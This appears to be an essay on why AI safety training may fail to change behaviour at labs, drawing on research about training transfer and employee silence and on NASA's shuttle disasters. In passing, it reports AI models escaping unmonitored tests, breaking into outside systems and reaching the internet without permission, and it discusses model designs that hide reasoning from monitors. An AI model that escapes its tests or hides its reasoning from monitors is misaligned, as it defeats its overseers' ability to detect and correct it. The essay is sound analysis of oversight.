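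In the trials of fair or good quality, the median effect on behaviour was 1.09, equivalent to a 78% chance that a trained person does better than an untrained one. Six of the thirteen effects come from one Swedish trial, but counting each trial once gives a similar median. Most of the courses in the review were short. The reviewers could count the sessions for 34 of them, and 23 of those had just one. So an hour or two of instruction can change what people do, at least when it teaches a concrete habit such as how to set up a desk.

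For symptoms, injuries and illnesses, the median effect was −0.04, or practically zero. Robson and colleagues recommend that employers keep training people but not expect large effects on health. In the Institute for Work & Health's *Training promotes safer practices* (2012), Robson explains that learning to sit properly helps only so much if a person has a wooden stool or a badly designed desk. An engineer who knows how to monitor a test is similarly limited without the computing capacity to do it.

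Part of the problem may be that injuries are hard to study. The trials behind the health figure followed people for between two weeks and a year, and many workers go that long without an injury, with or without training. Robson also told HR Reporter, in *How effective is health and safety training?*, that a new manager or work process can affect a company's injury figures, so it is hard to tell whether a course caused a change. Serious AI incidents are probably rarer than back pain, so an evaluator at a lab would do better to count how many tests ran with monitoring than to wait to see whether a model escapes from one.

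### When the training protects somebody else

Nearly all the workers in Robson and colleagues' trials were learning to protect their own backs, skin, hearing or voices. By contrast, if a model gets out of an engineer's unmonitored test and breaks into another company's systems, most of the damage falls on people outside the lab.

Bisbey and colleagues compared training meant to protect employees with training meant to protect outsiders, such as hospital team training for patient safety. Training meant to protect outsiders generally had weaker effects. It is also the closest comparison to AI in their data, so the figures in the table may be too optimistic for a lab.

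The difference may have several causes. A worker who ignores advice about lifting may be in pain the next morning, but one who risks somebody else's safety may never find out what happened. Protecting outsiders may also require more people to do their part. However, many people who take AI safety courses chose them because they worry about what AI could do to others, a concern that employees sent on compulsory training may not share. That concern could reduce the difference, but nobody has tested whether it does.

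### Bosses and colleagues

The classic evidence on the work environment comes from the psychologist Edwin Fleishman's study of foremen at International Harvester, an American manufacturer of farm machinery. *"Leadership climate" and supervisory behavior* (Fleishman, 1951) describes the study at length, and a journal article followed in 1953. The research was part of the Ohio State leadership studies. The company had sent foremen on a course that changed their attitudes about how to manage people. When researchers followed them up at work, most had gone back to their earlier views, except those whose own bosses believed in the new style and practised it.

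The finding is clearly relevant to the engineer, whose manager may never have taken a safety course. But nobody assigned foremen to bosses at random, so the supportive bosses may have worked in parts of the company where the new style was already common. Even with random assignment, a single study of a 1950s manufacturer couldn't settle the matter.

Blume, Ford and colleagues (2010), in *Transfer of Training*, pooled 89 studies and found that people apply more of their training when their work environment is supportive. Support mattered more for open skills, such as leadership, which require judgement, than for closed skills, such as using a piece of software. In a lab, switching on a standard monitoring tool is close to a closed skill, while deciding whether an unusual test needs extra monitoring and persuading a manager to pay for it are open skills. A lab's environment should therefore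 matter most for the parts of the job that a checklist can't cover.

Some of the apparent effect comes from how researchers collect data. If the same person rates both how supportive their workplace is and how much they use their training in one questionnaire, a good mood may raise both ratings. Blume and colleagues found that this method consistently made relationships look stronger. They also found that extra exercises before or after a course had only small effects on transfer, which is a reason not to expect too much from the written plans that helped the sales managers.

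In *Workplace Climate and Peer Support as Determinants of Training Transfer*, Martin (2010) addressed part of the measurement problem. Supervisors rated trainees' skills before and after a course, and the study did not rely on trainees for information about their workplace. Trainees improved more in a division with a better climate, as expected from Fleishman's study. But trainees in a poor climate who had peer support improved just as much as those in a good one. A few like-minded colleagues may therefore be able to sustain a habit without help from the wider organisation.

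The Swedish trial in Robson and colleagues' review suggests the same. Its participants were office computer users in nine organisations, whose working conditions are probably closer to an AI engineer's than a foreman's were. Researchers gave one session of feedback on the work environment to individuals, to supervisors only or to whole work groups. The effects on working practices averaged about 1.0 for individuals, 1.5 for supervisors and 2.2 for groups. The margins of error are too wide for much confidence in that order, but a lab could easily run a similar trial by training some teams together and others one person at a time.

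Peer support is limited in the engineer's case because colleagues can't move a launch date that someone else controls. They can still remind each other to check a test and share the work of setting up an alert.

### Whether the organisation has to change first

The most pessimistic account of corporate training is *The Great Training Robbery*, by Harvard Business School professor Michael Beer and two consultants (Beer, Finnström and Schrader, 2016). They say that most companies fail to turn what employees learn into changes in individual or organisational behaviour, or into better financial results. In *Why Leadership Training Fails*, they recommend changing roles, responsibilities and management first, then using training to support the change.

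The main example is a microelectronics division that put virtually all its salaried staff through a week-long programme on leadership and teamwork. Participants found it powerful, and surveys suggested that their attitudes had changed. A couple of years later, a new general manager asked for an assessment. Managers said that little had changed, and one senior member of staff said, "We are all more authoritarian than before." The managers blamed an unclear strategy, conflict between departments, office politics and the previous general manager's top-down style.

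Beer and colleagues also compare six companies from the 1980s. The five that began a major transformation by training hundreds or thousands of people made less progress than the one that began another way. They cite research by Amy Edmondson and Anita Woolley, which found that a programme to improve communication between managers and their subordinates worked better in units where people already felt free to speak up. This suggests that such training may be least effective in the teams that most need it.

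Some of their other evidence is weak. One manufacturer suffered several deaths at its plants despite spending $20 million on a safety training centre, but more people might have died without it. Three quarters of nearly 1,500 senior managers were dissatisfied with their companies' training departments, but this measures opinion rather than what trainees did. Only one company in the six-company comparison took a different approach, so its success could have had many other causes. Beer co-founded TruePoint, a consulting firm that specialises in organisational transformation, and both co-authors work there. All three therefore have a commercial interest in the view that companies should change the organisation before paying for courses.

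Their claim is too strong if it is about individual behaviour. Bisbey and colleagues found an effect of 0.61 on transfer, and Robson and colleagues found an effect of 1.09 on behaviour in randomised trials. Both results show that trained people often act differently at work. Grossman and Salas quote Blume and colleagues' conclusion that the question of whether training can transfer "has already been answered affirmatively". Grossman and Salas also repeat a 1982 estimate that only 10% of spending on training transfers to the job, but it is unclear what that means for behaviour, and the estimate fits poorly with the later measurements.

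The claim has more support for whole organisations. An effect of 0.20 on organisational safety is small, and Robson and colleagues found no reliable effect on health. Averages can also hide large differences between workplaces. An overall transfer effect of 0.61 could reflect an effect of 1.22 in half of all workplaces and none in the other half, where Beer and colleagues could be right. Companies that let researchers study their training may also take it more seriously than others, which would make the averages overstate the effect of a typical course.

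The type of training matters too. Beer and colleagues write mainly about leadership and teamwork, which are open skills, and Blume and colleagues found that the work environment matters most for these skills. Many of the safety trials taught specific physical habits. The conclusions of Beer and colleagues and the results of the trials can both be right if a short course is enough to get someone to adjust a chair but not to contradict their boss. Martin's result still counts against the idea that the organisation must always change first, because supportive colleagues were enough to overcome a poor climate.

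Beer and colleagues cite research by Seymour Lieberman at the University of Michigan, in which unionised workers who became supervisors took on pro-management attitudes. When a recession forced managers back to frontline work, they returned to pro-union attitudes. Of the evidence Beer and colleagues cite, this is the most troubling for AI safety. It gives some support to the worry that a lab may change its employees' views before they change its practice, and suggests that an alumnus who rises to a post with authority over releases may think about delays differently by the time they get there.

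Rand (2026), in *Why Training Employees Pays Off Twice*, reports that frontline staff at a Colombian government agency completed 10% more work in the 12 weeks after a training programme. Trained staff also needed less help from their managers, and Rand attributes nearly half of the total benefit to the time this freed up. Managers have good reason to welcome such training. But an engineer who returns from a safety course and asks for more monitoring three weeks before a launch takes up the manager's time, and may need computing capacity that the manager had promised to someone else.

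## Why employees with safety concerns stay silent

Weeks after a safety course, an engineer who remembers the training may find that nobody is monitoring a test and understand why that is dangerous. Many people in this position say nothing, even when the manager who could postpone the test sits a few desks away. Researchers have found several reasons for this, and a course can do much more about some of them than about others.

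### Reluctance to pass on bad news

People dislike delivering bad news, even when they did nothing to cause it. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser called this the *mum effect* in 1970, and later research attributed it to the discomfort of delivering such news. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, reviewed this work and concluded that hierarchy appears to intensify the effect. In several of the studies they cite, subordinates distorted what they told their superiors to minimise anything negative.

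The engineer might therefore mention the test but describe the missing monitor as a minor issue to fix after the launch. The manager then learns about the problem but not how serious it is.

Employees seem most likely to filter what they say when they are eager for promotion or don't trust their supervisor, though Milliken and colleagues call the evidence inconsistent. Labs recruit ambitious people, so many of their staff are probably eager for promotion.

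### How silence spreads

In 2000, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken proposed a model of *organisational silence*, in which keeping quiet becomes normal across an organisation. Employees talk to one another, watch what happens to colleagues, and form shared beliefs that speaking up is dangerous, futile or both. A new recruit can pick up these beliefs without seeing a manager punish anyone. The beliefs may also spread to other subjects, until employees regard nearly any concern as unwelcome.

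For their 2003 study, Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they considered important. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up. Another 27% could speak only to certain people or about certain issues, and most of this group felt able to discuss specific projects but not the organisation more generally. The subject employees most often avoided was the performance of a colleague or boss (mentioned by 37.5%), followed by problems with the organisation's processes or performance (35%).

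If an engineer can present an unmonitored test as a fault in one project, it is the kind of problem many respondents felt able to mention. But if a colleague forgot to set up the monitor, reporting the problem exposes the colleague's mistake, and if the team always runs its tests this way, reporting it means criticising how the organisation works.

In research on employee silence by Frances Milliken and Elizabeth Morrison of NYU Stern, the reason respondents gave most often was fear of a negative label, which could damage relationships they valued. One man who worked in information systems raised a concern about some policies and was told to shut up and that he was becoming a troublemaker. He couldn't risk losing his job, so he dropped the issue and became, in his words, a "yes man". The third most common reason was the belief that speaking up would make no difference.

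The 85% figure is easy to over-interpret. The respondents were part-time business students at one university who volunteered for a study of speaking up, with a chance of winning a restaurant voucher. The figure is also the share of people who had ever kept quiet, not the share of concerns that went unspoken, so someone who had raised nineteen concerns and withheld one would count towards it. A larger but cruder survey points the same way. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a poll of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

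### Beliefs that nobody tests

Employees may also stay silent because of assumptions they have never checked. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied employees' unspoken beliefs about when it is dangerous or improper to raise something with a superior. They first interviewed employees at a large corporation, who were reluctant to voice even suggestions meant to help the company. They then surveyed people elsewhere to see whether they held the same beliefs, and in two further studies developed questionnaires to measure five of these beliefs. The beliefs were common and helped explain silence that other known factors did not.

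A reader's summary, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists the five, which in plain terms are:

- The boss identifies with the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up damages a career.

The belief that people need solid data before raising a concern is a particular problem for the engineer, because there is no monitor to record whether the model did anything dangerous. Someone who waits for proof before complaining about missing monitoring may have to wait for an incident.

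Employees learn these beliefs from dealing with authority over time, according to *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (Glassenberg, 2012), so the engineer may have brought them from an earlier job. They are also hard to unlearn, because an employee who never speaks up won't find out that this manager would have been grateful.

Detert and Edmondson add that people don't always experience their reluctance as fear. In a passage that Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes, they write that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". A promise not to punish anyone may do little for an employee who feels this way and isn't consciously afraid. Training looks more promising, because an instructor could describe the five beliefs and ask the lab's managers to say which are false.

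Some of these beliefs may be true, however. The man in information systems was right to think that his superiors would resent criticism. Detert and Edmondson measured how widely people hold these beliefs and how well the beliefs predict silence, but not how often they are mistaken. A course that persuades staff to drop an accurate belief about their boss would do them a disservice.

### Fear and futility

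Some employees stay silent because they fear being penalized for speaking up, and others because they expect nothing to happen if they do. The two groups look the same from outside but need different remedies.

Employees who stay silent out of fear need protection, such as a way to report anonymously or a manager with a record of treating critics well. Those who think speaking up is futile need evidence that concerns change decisions, or access to somebody with the authority to change them. An engineer who believes that the launch date is fixed has little reason to use an anonymous reporting line, even if it is safe. Anonymity may even make the problem worse, since the recipient of the report can't easily ask a follow-up question. Conversely, a manager's reputation for acting on concerns may not reassure someone who expects that raising one will hurt their chances at the next promotion round.

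A review of hospital research, *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, also treats whether staff think speaking up is safe and whether they think it will work as separate influences. Having little power can weaken both beliefs, though. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys by Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, who found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in silence. An employee with little power has less chance of changing a decision and less protection against a vindictive boss.

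Psychological safety mainly addresses fear. Amy Edmondson's 1999 study, which established psychological safety as a team-level concept, covered 51 work teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more of what she called learning behaviour, such as asking for help and discussing mistakes. Once she took psychological safety into account, a team's confidence in its own ability was not associated with learning behaviour. This result doesn't settle how much the belief that speaking up is futile contributes to silence, because a team can be confident of doing its job well and still doubt that anyone above it will listen.

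Attempts to make staff less afraid of speaking up can also make them feel that speaking up is futile. *Interventions promoting employee “speaking-up” within healthcare workplaces* (Jones, Blake and colleagues, 2021) describes hospitals where executives toured the wards, invited concerns and promised to respond. Where the executives broke those promises, staff became less willing to take part in later schemes. A lab that asks its engineers for concerns and then ignores what they say may hear fewer concerns than if it had never asked.

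### The choice as a formula

A simple model helps to show what each remedy does. An employee speaks up if

*p* × *V* > *q* × *L*

where *p* is the chance that somebody heeds the concern, *V* is what the resulting change is worth to the employee, *q* is the chance of a penalty, and *L* is the size of the loss if the penalty comes. Futility means a low *p*. Fear means a high *q*, a high *L* or both.

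As an invented example, suppose an engineer thinks that if she raises a safety concern, there is a 5% chance the lab will act on it and a 10% chance she will be dismissed and lose shares worth $2 million. Her expected loss from speaking up is $200,000 (10% of $2 million). A 5% chance of success outweighs that loss only if the change is worth more than $4 million to her.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | *L* | *V* must exceed |
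|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | 10% | $2 million | $4 million |
| The manager is twice as likely to listen | 10% | 10% | $2 million | $2 million |
| A penalty is half as likely | 5% | 5% | $2 million | $2 million |
| Both of these changes | 10% | 5% | $2 million | $1 million |
| The engineer has less to lose | 5% | 10% | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| The manager almost never listens | 1% | 10% | $2 million | $20 million |

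Few people would give up $4 million to have one test monitored. The benefit to the world may be large, but *V* is only what the engineer would give up for it. Most unmonitored tests also do no harm, so even someone very worried about AI may put a modest value on having one monitored.

A course on AI risk may raise *V*, because people who understand a danger usually care more about preventing it. It does not change *p*, *q* or *L*. If the course triples *V* for the engineer, from $1 million to $3 million, the engineer still keeps quiet at the original values of *p*, *q* and *L*, but would speak up if the manager were twice as likely to listen or a penalty were half as likely. Training could therefore appear useless in one lab and effective in another, even if it changed the participants by the same amount.

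A course in how to raise concerns might help somewhat more. Employees who argue more clearly could be more likely to succeed, and those who wrongly believe that managers punish critics could learn otherwise. But the actual risk of punishment depends on the managers, who may not take the course.

The formula also explains why ten people can notice the problem and all stay silent. Each benefits if the test gets a monitor, whoever asks for it, but only the person who asks risks the penalty. Each can reasonably hope somebody else will go first. Speaking as a group would help, since a manager can't punish ten engineers as easily as one.

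Some employees speak up because they would be ashamed not to, whatever the odds, and some gain a reputation for good judgement by doing so. Detert and Edmondson found that others regard speaking up as improper and never weigh the costs and benefits.

### Trials of training people to speak up

Hospitals provide most of the experiments, because a nurse or junior doctor who notices a mistake may have only minutes to challenge a senior colleague. *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues, 2016) reports one of the most direct tests. The participants were fully qualified anaesthetists from five Boston institutions, attending a compulsory course on managing crises. A 50-minute workshop used presentations and role-play to teach them how to speak up.

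Every participant also went through a simulated case with three problems, one caused by a surgeon, one by a nurse and one by another anaesthetist. The researchers randomly assigned 35 people to take the workshop before the simulation and 36 to take it afterwards. They then studied video recordings to see who had spoken up, and found no statistically significant difference between the groups for any of the three problems. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) reports that only 25% of participants challenged the other anaesthetist.

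No careers or patients' lives depended on the simulation, so the penalty for speaking up was presumably small. When the researchers asked participants what had held them back, the most common answers were uncertainty about the issue, stereotypes of others on the team, familiarity with the person, respect for experience and expected repercussions. An AI safety course could reduce the uncertainty, because an engineer who understands monitoring will be surer that its absence is a problem, but it would not obviously reduce the engineer's respect for a more experienced colleague.

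The trial had about 35 people in each group, so a comparison had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was around 0.67 standard deviations or more. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from a single short workshop, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers had a better result. O'Donovan and McAuliffe report that trainee anaesthetists spoke up more after learning a rule for challenging a colleague twice. But the instructors had expected much higher scores, and they had told participants that the simulation would include opportunities to speak up, a kind of prompt that an engineer under pressure to launch will not get.

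Courses in assertive communication have had more encouraging results among nurses. Across nine studies with 804 participants, training improved speaking up about medical errors by an average of 0.58 standard deviations, which means a trained nurse has a 66% chance of doing better than an untrained one. The margin of error runs from 0.14 to 1.03, so the true average effect could be anywhere from slight to very large. Nurses may gain more than qualified anaesthetists because hospitals have traditionally expected nurses to defer to doctors, which gives training more of a habit to correct.

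Broader reviews are less positive. O'Donovan and McAuliffe examined 14 interventions intended to improve psychological safety or speaking up in healthcare, and found mixed results. Jones and colleagues reviewed 34 studies, most of them inconclusive. The vast majority measured people's perceptions, or their behaviour in a simulation or classroom, and not what they later did on the wards. Those outcomes are much easier to change than what people do at work weeks later, which is what the second link in the engineer's case is about.

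The details that Jones and colleagues collected suggest that the effect of rank on speaking up is especially hard to change through training. After one course, Korean medical students felt more confident about speaking up when a colleague made a mistake, but their confidence stayed low when the mistake was a senior doctor's. An American programme for nursing students had a similar result. Irish researchers taught interns to speak up to senior staff and found better knowledge and attitudes but no change in behaviour. This last result is weaker than it sounds because they tested the interns on breaking bad news to patients and relatives, which the course does not seem to have covered.

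Such training still has some value. It is inexpensive, and participants in Raemer and colleagues' study said that a set procedure for speaking up and a second opinion had both helped them. A lab's procedure could be as simple as requiring anyone who finds a test running without monitoring to tell a named person the same day. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* describes how hospital staff simplified the route for nurses to raise concerns after concluding that communication training alone was not enough. The paper warns that some front-line staff may hold back even where a hospital strongly opposes retaliation.

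### What staff at AI companies stand to lose

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, a 2023 study by Ali, Christin and colleagues, draws on interviews with people whose job was to bring ethics into product development at technology companies. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, found it hard to express ethics in the metrics that managers reward, and lost useful contacts whenever the company reorganised its teams. Raising an issue became a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds. Employees formally responsible for ethics can therefore face much the same choice as engineers about whether to speak up.

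In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and others in the industry and interviewed 21. Their ethical concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Many had identified a problem but lacked the power to resolve it, or couldn't afford to lose their job. The researchers concluded that teaching people to spot ethical issues is not enough, and that engineers need more collective power to act on them. The participants came from a much wider group than the staff of today's leading AI labs, who usually have more savings and better job prospects elsewhere, but also more equity to lose.

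Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 shows how much money an employee can risk by refusing to stay silent. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, putting about $2 million at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders who raise concerns.

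If he regarded the loss as certain and saw only a 5% chance of changing anything, the formula would favour refusing only if he valued the change at more than $40 million. He more likely valued the freedom to criticise OpenAI for its own sake. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. Most employees would give up that freedom for less money, and a company that wants silence needs to deter only most of its staff.

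After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not. It removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from the promise, unless the company had made the same promise in return. AIWI cites an online post which said more than 500 former employees had signed and only five had publicly confirmed their release. Others may have been released without publicly confirming it, but former employees who are unsure whether the promise still binds them may keep quiet anyway.

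The change made it safer to criticise OpenAI after leaving. It did little for the engineer, who still works at a lab and would lose any unvested shares if dismissed. Employees may also stay silent to keep their influence. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report for the US State Department by the company Gladstone AI, which consulted more than 200 experts, including lab staff. Many of those who shared concerns thought that whistleblowing publicly would probably end their ability to influence key decisions later.

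This is a particular problem for people who joined a lab to make it safer. The more they care about future decisions, the more it hurts to be shut out of them. Training that raises *V* may therefore also raise *L*, and a sensible, committed employee can keep saving their influence for a more important occasion that never comes. But this fear is about going public, and telling a manager that a monitor is missing should be much less risky.

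Labs have internal reporting channels for concerns that employees don't want to take to their manager. Yet current and former employees who have spoken to campaigners for whistleblower protection say that many of their colleagues don't know about these channels, don't understand them or don't trust them. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. Another expected that reporting a concern would lead to subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal. Losing interesting projects is harder to prove as retaliation than being fired, so laws against retaliation may offer little protection from it. These accounts may not be typical, because employees who trust the channels have less reason to talk to campaigners, and nobody seems to have published a representative survey.

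Anonymity may not reassure them either. AIWI lists a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to identify employees who could have leaked information to journalists. Companies have legitimate reasons to investigate leaks, and there is no suggestion that OpenAI used the tool on internal safety reports, but an engineer could still reasonably worry that an anonymous report would be traced to them.

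In all six of AIWI's cases with named whistleblowers from AI and technology companies, the person raised the concern internally first, and the company eventually changed something. But AIWI chose its cases from more than 70, and people who raised a concern, achieved nothing and stayed quiet afterwards are unlikely to appear in such a collection. Three of the six whistleblowers founded organisations, while one won two legal cases against Tesla and still can't find work.

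### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company and the researchers disagree about why, and the dispute matters here mainly because of what other employees may conclude from it.

All three had pressed OpenAI to preserve *monitorability*, the ability to see what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account. Over the summer, Balesni and others wrote a proposal for AI companies to agree not to pursue designs that hide this reasoning. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he had OpenAI's permission to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and gave him a version without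 company secrets. Korbak was on the team that worked with METR, an independent evaluator, on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

On 1 September, a news site reported that OpenAI's latest model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Greenblatt. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three.

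OpenAI's research leaders said that the three fired researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described. In their statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they insisted that the decision "was not about" safety concerns and that OpenAI has never fired anyone for raising such concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved using Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

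The researchers deny leaking confidential information, and so does Greenblatt. They say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. In a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says the company cited how he communicated with METR as its reason for firing him, although talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI really fired him for raising concerns about monitorability. Wang says she was told she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem.

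Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the evidence from the investigation. Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerated criticism. Three weeks before his dismissal, according to The Standard, Korbak wrote publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. The researchers also wrote in their letter that staff could disagree openly until the dismissals, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. But a company can tolerate general criticism and still act against people who press it on a particular design, and three critics of the same design lost their jobs on the same day.

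Their former colleagues have to guess whether OpenAI punished the three for their views, with little more information than the public has. Even if they think it only somewhat likely, their estimate of *q* should go up. Korbak says colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He is not a neutral source, and nobody has published a survey of how common this fear is.

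If OpenAI's account is accurate, it should reassure an engineer who wants to tell a manager about a missing monitor, since that involves no outsiders and no secrets. It is less reassuring if the engineer wants an outside expert's opinion first. Korbak has asked companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with outside auditors. Such rules would help whichever account is true, because engineers who know what is allowed have less to fear from an honest conversation.

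## What happens to warnings that reach managers

An engineer who reports an unmonitored test has done most of what safety trainers can ask. The outcome then depends on a manager, who may postpone the test, refuse, pass the warning to someone more senior, or agree and do nothing. Sherry reports in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* that in 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, to "pivot to safety" by putting more resources into safeguards and rushing less to release models. Kokotajlo says that Altman claimed to agree but that very little changed.

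### Why a manager may reject a sound warning

Delaying a launch can be expensive for a lab, while much of the damage from an accident falls on others. Suppose one unmonitored test in 1,000 goes badly wrong and causes $1 billion of damage, and a monitor would prevent half of that damage. The monitor would prevent an average of $500,000 of damage per test (0.001 × 0.5 × $1 billion), so it is well worth having even if installing it delays a launch and costs the lab $200,000. But if only a tenth of the damage falls on the lab, a manager who counts only the lab's losses values the monitor at $50,000 and refuses to install it.

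The engineer and the manager in this example agree on every fact, so sending the manager on the same course wouldn't settle the argument unless it changed whose losses the manager considers. Competition makes the manager more likely to refuse a delay, because a delay hurts the lab more when a rival may release first.

Managers also decide, sometimes without noticing, whether a launch requires proof of safety or stopping it requires proof of danger. An unanswered safety question is enough to stop the launch only in the first case. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, warned against launching Challenger in the cold because they feared that rubber seals in the boosters might fail. The night before the launch, NASA managers challenged their evidence, which came from only a few flights, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. Some of the engineers later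 said that NASA normally made them prove a launch was safe, but that night they had to prove it was unsafe.

Some managers seem to take a warning as a judgement on their own ability. In *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (2014), Nathanael Fast, Ethan Burris and Caroline Bartel found that managers who doubted their own ability asked employees for less input, and their employees spoke up less. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers made some participants feel less capable as managers. These participants sought less input, gave a worse evaluation to an employee who spoke up, and were less willing to act on the employee's idea. Defensiveness helped explain the effect.

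Burris's earlier paper, *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), reports a field study and two experiments comparing employees who challenged the way things were done with employees who spoke up in support of it. Managers saw the challengers as more threatening and less loyal, and so rated them as worse performers and endorsed their ideas less. The experiments make it less likely that the field study's results only reflect weak performers complaining more.

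An AI safety course could make this problem worse. After a week on model evaluations, an engineer may know more about monitoring than the manager does, and an insecure manager may resent that. But the course could also teach the engineer to present the monitor as a way to meet a commitment the company has already made. That should sound more supportive than saying the team runs its tests badly, though it won't help if the company has made no such commitment. None of these studies took place in an AI lab, so it is unclear how much insecurity or defensiveness matters there.

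### How repeated escapes make a risk seem normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that people at NASA had largely followed their own procedures, so her explanation of the decision doesn't depend on anyone being insecure or reckless. The designers had never intended hot gas to damage the booster seals, but it had done so on earlier flights. Engineers analysed the damage and judged it acceptable, and the shuttles returned safely. The engineers then came to expect that much damage, so somewhat worse damage on a later flight looked like a small change. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*.

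Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, objected to treating those flights as evidence of safety. The seals weren't supposed to erode at all, so each eroded seal was a sign that engineers didn't understand something.

NASA went through a similar process with the foam that insulated the shuttle's external fuel tank. The original specifications prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle. On Columbia's first flight in 1981, debris damaged the heat-resistant tiles, and workers had to replace more than 300. Engineers later said they would have struggled to clear the shuttle for launch if they had known this would happen. Foam kept coming off on later flights, but the crews returned safely, and over the years managers came to regard the foam loss as a maintenance problem.

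NASA's managers had evidence that debris could seriously endanger a shuttle. In 1988, debris left 707 marks on the shuttle Atlantis and knocked off a tile. The tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate, and without that plate the heat of re-entry might have burned through. In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit one of Atlantis's boosters. The group that analysed launch footage recommended classifying this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have obliged NASA to resolve the problem, or show it was harmless, before the next launch. Managers had classified every earlier known loss of foam from that part of the tank as an in-flight anomaly. This time, they asked for a study instead. They set its deadline after the next launch, then moved it to after Columbia's flight as well.

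Before the Columbia accident, NASA's schedule gave managers a reason to discount warnings. The agency had promised to launch a key section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, and its headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Senior managers told the board that investigated the accident that there had been no undue pressure to meet the date. Staff in both the shuttle and station programmes disagreed, and the board believed them.

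At a review before the next launch, a presenter noted that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights and concluded that the tank was safe to fly. But if the chance of a fatal foam strike had been 1 in 100 on every flight, NASA would still have had about a one-in-three chance of completing 112 flights without one (0.99¹¹² ≈ 0.32). A long run of safe flights rules out a very large risk, but it is only weak evidence against a smaller risk that is still too high to accept.

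Uneventful tests at an AI lab are even weaker evidence of safety if nobody monitored them. NASA's engineers could at least count the marks on the tiles after every landing. According to DT Next, a review by OpenAI in September 2026 found past cases in which models had reached the internet unnoticed and without permission. A team can therefore point to a long record of apparently safe tests without knowing that models escaped during several of them.

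### Columbia and the requests for photographs

About 80 seconds after Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a large piece of foam struck its left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* uses emails, logs and transcripts to trace what happened next almost hour by hour.

Engineers saw the strike on film the next day and thought it might have damaged the wing, but no camera had a clear view. They wanted the military to photograph Columbia in orbit. That afternoon, before any analysis had begun, senior managers told colleagues that the strike posed no safety issue. Engineers and contractors nevertheless made three separate requests for images:

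1. On Friday 17 January, Bob Page, chair of the group that analysed launch footage, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center. Hale agreed to explore the possibility.
2. On Tuesday 21 January, Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, asked Lambert Austin, NASA's head of shuttle systems integration, what it would take to get images. White was acting on concerns from employees in the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers studying the strike. Austin phoned the Defense Department but stressed that he was only gathering information.
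3. The same day, the Debris Assessment Team asked its NASA co-chair, Rodney Rocha, to seek images. He emailed Paul Shack, a manager in the engineering directorate: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

Rocha went through his own department because managers from the mission's chain of command had taken little part in the team's work. According to the board, because the request came by this route, shuttle managers saw it as something engineers would like to have rather than something the flight needed.

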